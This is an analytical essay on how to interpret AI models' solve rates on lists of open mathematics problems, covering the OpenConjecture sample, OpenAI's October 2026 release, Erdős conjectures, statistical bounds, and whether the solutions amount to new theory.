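Few lists of open problems are random samples, so a solve rate usually applies only to the problems on the list. Jenne and colleagues, however, drew their 200 OpenConjecture papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave the conjectures to GPT models in three passes. The second and third passes covered only the conjectures still unresolved, and the model also received the earlier attempts.

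| Pass | Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |
| Total | | 200 | 70 | 55 | |

In the first pass, the model read the whole paper and could search the web, which made that pass more expensive than the second. Jenne and colleagues then turned off web search because some replies looked more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem.

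The models produced purported solutions to 125 of the 200 conjectures (63%). A new instance of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84% of them, which leaves about 105 conjectures, or 53%. Because the sample is random, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, but this accounts only for chance in which conjectures were sampled. No expert verified the solutions, and a reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the solver. Some of the counterexamples probably exploit loose wording. Nine of the proofs were of conjectures that a later preprint had settled, although in three of those the model gave an independent argument.

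Jenne and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates of newly solved open problems. But if half of the 105 surviving answers were wrong or irrelevant, the models would still have settled about a quarter of the sample. At the median prices, all three passes on one conjecture cost about $3.

The failed attempts are harder to assess. In the third pass, the median unresolved reply contained eight statements with proofs and appeared close to a solution. Some partial work was useful, since seven of the 11 proofs from the third pass built on earlier attempts. In other cases, a later model found that the earlier approach could not work.

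### OpenAI's October release

For its October 2026 release, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group counts as one result, the solve rate is about 9%. OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). That suggests little human guidance, though OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

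The 9% includes partial results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Counting only the full solutions gives about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted.

Leech and colleagues' figure of 42% for Lean proofs is probably a share of manuscripts, although they give it in their account of the 372 problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals, which is also 42%. One problem can have several manuscripts, so the share of problems with a Lean proof could be higher or lower. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

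OpenAI estimated that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This average excludes the roughly 3,600 problems without a result. If the model also spent three hours on each of those, it used about 32 hours per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly price three hours at $100 to $1,000, so each result would cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with the failures included. GPT-6 Astra's official run on *FrontierMath Erdős* cost about $10,000 per solution.

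The best-known result in the release is an exception to these averages. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and OpenAI says the proof did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of computing.

The meaning of the 9% also depends on how OpenAI gathered the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues call them major open problems, and contrast the result with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate could have fallen because the problems were harder or because OpenAI spent less on each, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had become weaker.

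### The most-discussed problems

djbinder measured progress on famous problems instead. The analysis, from December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

This is strong evidence that mathematics has sped up, but it doesn't measure any model's solve rate. A problem counts as solved no matter who solved it, how many attempts it took or how much it cost, and some recent solutions came from people who had heavy AI assistance. AI companies also have more reason to attempt a famous problem than an obscure one. The ranking favours problems from large fields and problems with a standard name. If the mentions include papers written after a problem was solved, publicity from the solution could also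 have moved that problem up the list.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance. Language models compared pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273, and a statistical model combined their judgments into a ranking. The builders gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models full weight and two Chinese model families slightly less, and they describe these weights as modelling choices. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the top 500 (18%) among the problems that OpenAI's October release apparently solved. That is twice the rate on OpenAI's own pool, although both rates count solutions from the same set of papers.

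Partial solutions make solve rates uncertain. ProofAtlas labels 243 of its 500 problems as open with some subcases solved, so counting solved subcases could greatly change the solve rate on this list. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems on existing lists, such as Hilbert's and Smale's, a "crude metric" of AI's contribution to mathematics.

### Why rates on different lists are not comparable

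| Problems | Effort | Check | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random conjectures from new papers | Three passes, about $3 at median prices | Same model as the solver | 53% |
| 100 OEIS conjectures | Up to $200 each | Lean | 44% for the best model |
| 100 most-discussed problems | Any number of people and models, no cost limit | Varies | 32% in six months |
| OpenAI's pool of about 4,000 | About three hours of computing per result | Lean for some manuscripts | 9%, including partial results |
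| 68 selected Erdős conjectures | Up to $300 each | Lean | 3% for the best model |

The mix of easy and hard problems can by itself produce large differences in solve rate. Suppose a model solves half of all easy conjectures and 1% of hard ones. It would score about 40% on a list where 80% of the conjectures are easy, and about 6% on a list where only 10% are.

A solve rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 59% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem on FrontierMath: Open Problems, but only once per conjecture in the official Erdős test.

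The type of solution also differs between lists. Counterexamples made up 56% of the claimed solutions to the OpenConjecture sample and 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release. One likely reason is that mathematicians had not thoroughly tested all the conjectures in their new papers. A model that is good at finding counterexamples would therefore have a larger advantage on OpenConjecture.

Comparisons between models are safer when they all attempt the same list with the same budget, but the result still applies only to that list. Epoch AI expects progress on Erdős problems to go along with progress in mathematics generally, but calls this inference "not airtight" because the problems are not a sample from every field.

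### How much a score of zero rules out

Four of the five models in the first Erdős test solved none of the 68 conjectures. A score of zero doesn't mean that a model has no chance of solving any of them. If the model solves each conjecture with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it solves none is $(1-p)^{68}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

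$$(1-p)^{68} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/68} \approx 0.043.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a solve rate of up to 4.3%, at which a model would solve about three conjectures per run on average. This bound holds for the average probability even if some conjectures are easier than others, because unequal probabilities with the same average make a score of zero less likely.

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a rate of 2.9%, which is below that bound. If all five models were equally able and only two attempts succeeded, both successes would come from the same model about one time in five. So the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better.

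The additional attempts are more convincing. Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, while every other model failed at both. Astra also failed consistently. Of the 63 conjectures it never solved, it made two to five complete attempts at 56, 172 in total, so most of those failures were probably not bad luck.

None of these calculations applies to the other Erdős problems, since Bloom deliberately chose conjectures that seemed difficult. A longer list would give a tighter bound. A model would have to fail on 299 problems in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

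### Scores when some problems have no solution

The highest possible score on FrontierMath: Open Problems is unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of its 50 problems are unsolvable in the required form, which would put the maximum between 60% and 90%, or 30 to 45 problems.

Suppose a model solves 15 of the 50 problems. Its score is 30%, but it has solved a third of the solvable problems if 45 are solvable and half if 30 are. Saturation is also hard to recognise from the score, because a model that solved 30 problems might have solved every solvable one or might have 15 left.

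Unsolvable problems also weaken the evidence from a score of zero. With one attempt per problem, failing all 50 would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% on the solve rate if every problem were solvable. If only 30 were solvable, the bound for those 30 would be 9.5%. Lean benchmarks mostly avoid this because they accept disproofs.

### New theory or known methods?

Epoch AI expects its benchmark to help show when AI starts developing new theory to solve problems. It accepts that nobody can know in advance which problems, if any, will need new theory, and that people can find out only by analyzing the solutions. Bloom thinks solutions to the selected Erdős conjectures would very likely contain important new ideas, but he and Adamczewski caution that combining existing techniques may be enough to solve some of the conjectures.

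OpenAI's October release contains examples of such combinations. To prove the result about the zeta function, the model developed a new sieve, a tool number theorists use to study primes. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick in two other solutions, which is to replace a manifold with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer writes that the two problems could hardly be further apart and calls the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) credits all 372 results with clever new ideas that mathematicians could use further once they understood them.

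Using a known construction where no specialist had thought to try it is a real mathematical contribution, but it is different from building a theory. Theories usually introduce new concepts, and the models in the OpenConjecture study added no definitions of their own in 340 of 410 replies (83%). Jenne and colleagues regard new definitions as only one possible sign of novelty, and a model with a larger budget might behave differently.

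A solve rate is also a poor measure of the ability to build theory, because it leaves out theory that doesn't settle a problem on the list. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A model that discovered such lemmas could still score zero, and applying known methods persistently could be enough to score well.

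The solutions are more informative than the solve rate. Because the builder fixes the list of problems in advance, experts can read every solution, not just those a company chose to announce, and count how many needed a new concept. Understanding a solution takes time even when Lean has already accepted the proof. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 1 with a sequence of matrices, and Bloom found that the argument was more natural in terms of lattices while he was trying to understand it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the current explanations of Astra's solutions as placeholders until human experts write full papers.
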